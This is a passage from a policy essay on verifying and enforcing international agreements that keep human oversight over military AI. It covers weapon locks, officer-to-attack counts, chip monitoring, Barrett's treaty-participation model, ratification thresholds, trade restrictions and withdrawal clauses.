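Locks on weapons could enforce human oversight before an attack takes place. Some nuclear weapons cannot explode until someone enters a code, and a drone could similarly require a new code from an officer for each authorised group of attacks. Inspectors could check that the locks were in place, but an army could still remove them when a war began or have a machine enter the codes.

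Counting attacks and officers might reveal more than inspecting software or video. The side under attack knows roughly how many attacks it suffered, and an inspector can count the officers qualified to approve them. If ten officers were on duty while their drones made 1,000 attacks in an hour, each attack got at most 36 seconds of an officer's time on average. This method catches only gross violations, but it requires no access to software or video, and the number of officers is hard to inflate.

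Most recent research deals with a different problem, how to check limits on the development and large-scale use of AI. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six approaches, including security features built into AI chips, monitoring devices attached to them and programmes for whistleblowers. They concentrate on facilities with thousands of advanced chips, and they warn that developers have yet to build or properly test much of the technology. A drone can carry all the computing it needs on one small board, so chip monitoring would miss it. If a company runs its management system in a data centre, a monitor might confirm which system is running, but not whether a director reads its proposals.

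Whistleblowers can report facts that machines miss, such as an order to approve everything. But delegating more work to AI leaves fewer potential witnesses. If an army rushes a hundred reviewers, any of them might talk, but if it has replaced them all, the only witnesses may be the few engineers who changed the setting.

| Check | What it can detect | How soon | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
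| Sealed records of attacks | Attacks with no recorded human order | Months later | Sensors and intelligence sources |
| Locks that need an officer's code | Missing or altered locks | At the next inspection | Part of the weapon's design |
| Counting officers and attacks | Far too few people for the work | Weeks later | Staffing |
| Monitors on data-centre chips | Undeclared large-scale use of AI | Perhaps within days | Some of the centre's activity |
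| Whistleblowers | Orders to skip or rush reviews | Unpredictable | Whatever the witness knows |

These checks would probably catch an army that fought a long campaign without human control, but probably not one that kept people in charge for years and removed them in the first hour of a war, because the slower checks would come too late to matter.

### Why treaties tend to be small or shallow

Detecting a violation matters only if somebody responds to it, and there is no world government to do so. The economist Scott Barrett starts from that fact in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), where he asks which treaties would last if every state were free to join or leave and acted in its own interest. A treaty is *self-enforcing* if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

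In a simplified version with invented numbers, each of 20 identical states would lose 5 by restraining itself, and its restraint would give every state, including itself, a benefit of 2. No state will do this alone, because it would lose 5 to gain 2. If three states restrain themselves together, each gains 6 and loses 5, so each comes out 1 ahead. If one of the three left, the other two would each gain only 4 while losing 5, so they would give up too, and the one that left would fall from 1 to 0. All three therefore stay. A fourth state would rather remain outside, where it gains 6 and loses nothing, than join and end up with 8 − 5, or 3.

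The treaty stops at three members, each of them 1 better off. If all 20 had joined, each would have been 35 better off.

Now suppose each state's restraint is worth only 0.3 to every state. Members then gain from restraint only if there are at least 17 of them, and for the same reasons the treaty ends up with 17. Nearly every state joins, but each member gains only 0.1, and each would gain just 1 even if all 20 joined. More states join when less is at stake because the treaty needs every member. When more is at stake, a few states have enough reason to continue without the rest, so the others can leave the restraint to them.

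Barrett's result is a reason not to judge a treaty by its number of signatures, but it has to be adapted to fit the delegation of military decisions. In the model, a state outside the treaty only shares the benefit of other states' restraint, as a country gets cleaner air when its neighbours pollute less. A state that delegates military decisions while its rivals keep people in them also gains a lead over those rivals. In the delegation game, a player that held back alone got −5, against −3 if it delegated too. Three powers would therefore not keep up their restraint for long if a fourth, equally strong, refused to do the same.

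### Thresholds and trade

A treaty can deal with that danger by taking effect only once certain states have joined. Suppose an oversight treaty required ratification by the United States, China and Russia. Each could ratify it without risk, since none would have to restrain itself until all three had ratified. If the payoffs resemble those of the delegation game, each state then chooses between a payoff of 0 with the treaty and −3 without it.

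In Barrett's setting, a threshold like this is not fully credible. If 19 of the 20 states had ratified and the last refused, the 19 would still gain 33 each by going ahead, so the last state could expect them to change the terms. The threshold is more credible for AI weapons than for pollution, because rivals in an arms race would be worse off if they went ahead without a major competitor.

A treaty that takes effect only after certain named states ratify it gives each of them a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, requires 44 named states to ratify it. Several never have, including the United States, so the treaty has not taken effect. An oversight treaty should name as few states as possible. It should also say that its limits lapse if one of them leaves. Otherwise, a state could ratify, wait for the others to restrain themselves, and then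 withdraw.

Trade restrictions can bring in states that a ratification threshold alone would not. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade in the harmful chemicals with countries outside it. It took effect only after at least eleven parties, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett argues that an outsider loses little trade under such restrictions while a treaty has few members, but loses so much once most of its trading partners have joined that it joins too. Every UN member eventually joined the Protocol, though cheap substitutes for the chemicals and money for poorer countries also helped.

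The nearest equivalent for AI would be an agreement among members to sell advanced chips only to each other. That would put heavy pressure on small countries with no chip industry, but these are the states whose delegation matters least. It would put much less pressure on China, which makes its own chips, and none on the United States if it refused to join, since American companies design most of the best chips.

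A member could still cheat in secret. If the others find out, they can respond by delegating too, as in the repeated delegation game. This threat is credible because rivalry makes it in their interest to carry it out, but doing so would end the restraint the treaty was meant to secure.

### Four kinds of agreement

A protocol under the CCW could include every major military power, but only on terms that the least willing of them would accept. Judging by current positions, those terms would be close to existing law. Making such a protocol binding would add little, though it would give states recognised grounds to complain when another state broke it and a reason to write its limits into their own laws.

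States could instead leave the consensus forum, as Løvold expects the serious ones to do. After CCW talks produced only weak limits on landmines and none on cluster bombs, groups of willing states wrote the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 and the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008. The UN General Assembly can also adopt a treaty by majority vote, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus.

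The United States, Russia and China joined neither the mine treaty nor the cluster bomb treaty. These treaties can still affect outsiders by making a weapon disreputable. Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them. But in 2023, the United States sent cluster shells from its stocks to Ukraine, which needed them. If competition removes people from decisions, disapproval will restrain states least when they are under the most pressure to compete. A similar treaty might do more to stop obedient weapons from spreading to its members' police forces, which are not under pressure from a foreign enemy.

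A pact among a few powers would bind the states that matter most, and small numbers help in other ways too. Kapelko argues that when there are only a few AI laboratories, each can expect to deal with the others again and can see when one breaks an agreement. He cites diamond dealers who enforced their bargains by excluding cheats. Great powers will certainly keep dealing with each other, but violations are harder for them to see and they have less to exclude each other from. The 1987 missile treaty, a two-party agreement, eliminated over 2,600 missiles, but the United States left in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a forbidden one, which Russia denied.

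Reciprocal declarations are the quickest option. In the autumn of 1991, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty, a ratification vote or inspectors. American officials later doubted that Russia had kept all its promises, but they had no agreed way to check. The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on nuclear decisions also needed no treaty, and it too has no agreed way to check compliance.

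| Form | Who would probably join | What binding force adds |
|---|---|---|
| CCW protocol | Most states, including the powers if the text is weak | A recognised complaint and national laws |
| Treaty outside the CCW | Many states, without the United States or Russia | Restraint among members and some stigma for outsiders |
| Pact among a few powers | The states with the most capable weapons, if they want it | Inspection rights and notice before anyone leaves |
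| Reciprocal declarations | Any two leaders who agree | Nothing, since they are not binding |

A party to the first three can withdraw, but a binding treaty can still delay its exit, as the Mine Ban Treaty shows. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined. The treaty could not stop them, but it made them wait six months after giving notice. If any of them had been at war when the six months ended, it would have had to remain a member until the war was over. An oversight treaty with the same clause would keep members from withdrawing during a war, when they would most want to drop human control, though they might still disobey it.

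A short notice period for withdrawal also matters less here than in ordinary arms control. Six months' warning of a new missile programme is short because a rival may need years to respond. But if an army announces that it will stop requiring human approval, its rival can change the same setting on its own machines the day the notice expires. A state that leaves openly therefore gains almost no lead, and one that wants a lead has to cheat while it is still a member. This makes inspection rights, which the 1987 treaty included and the 1991 declarations lacked, more important to an oversight treaty than strict limits on withdrawal.
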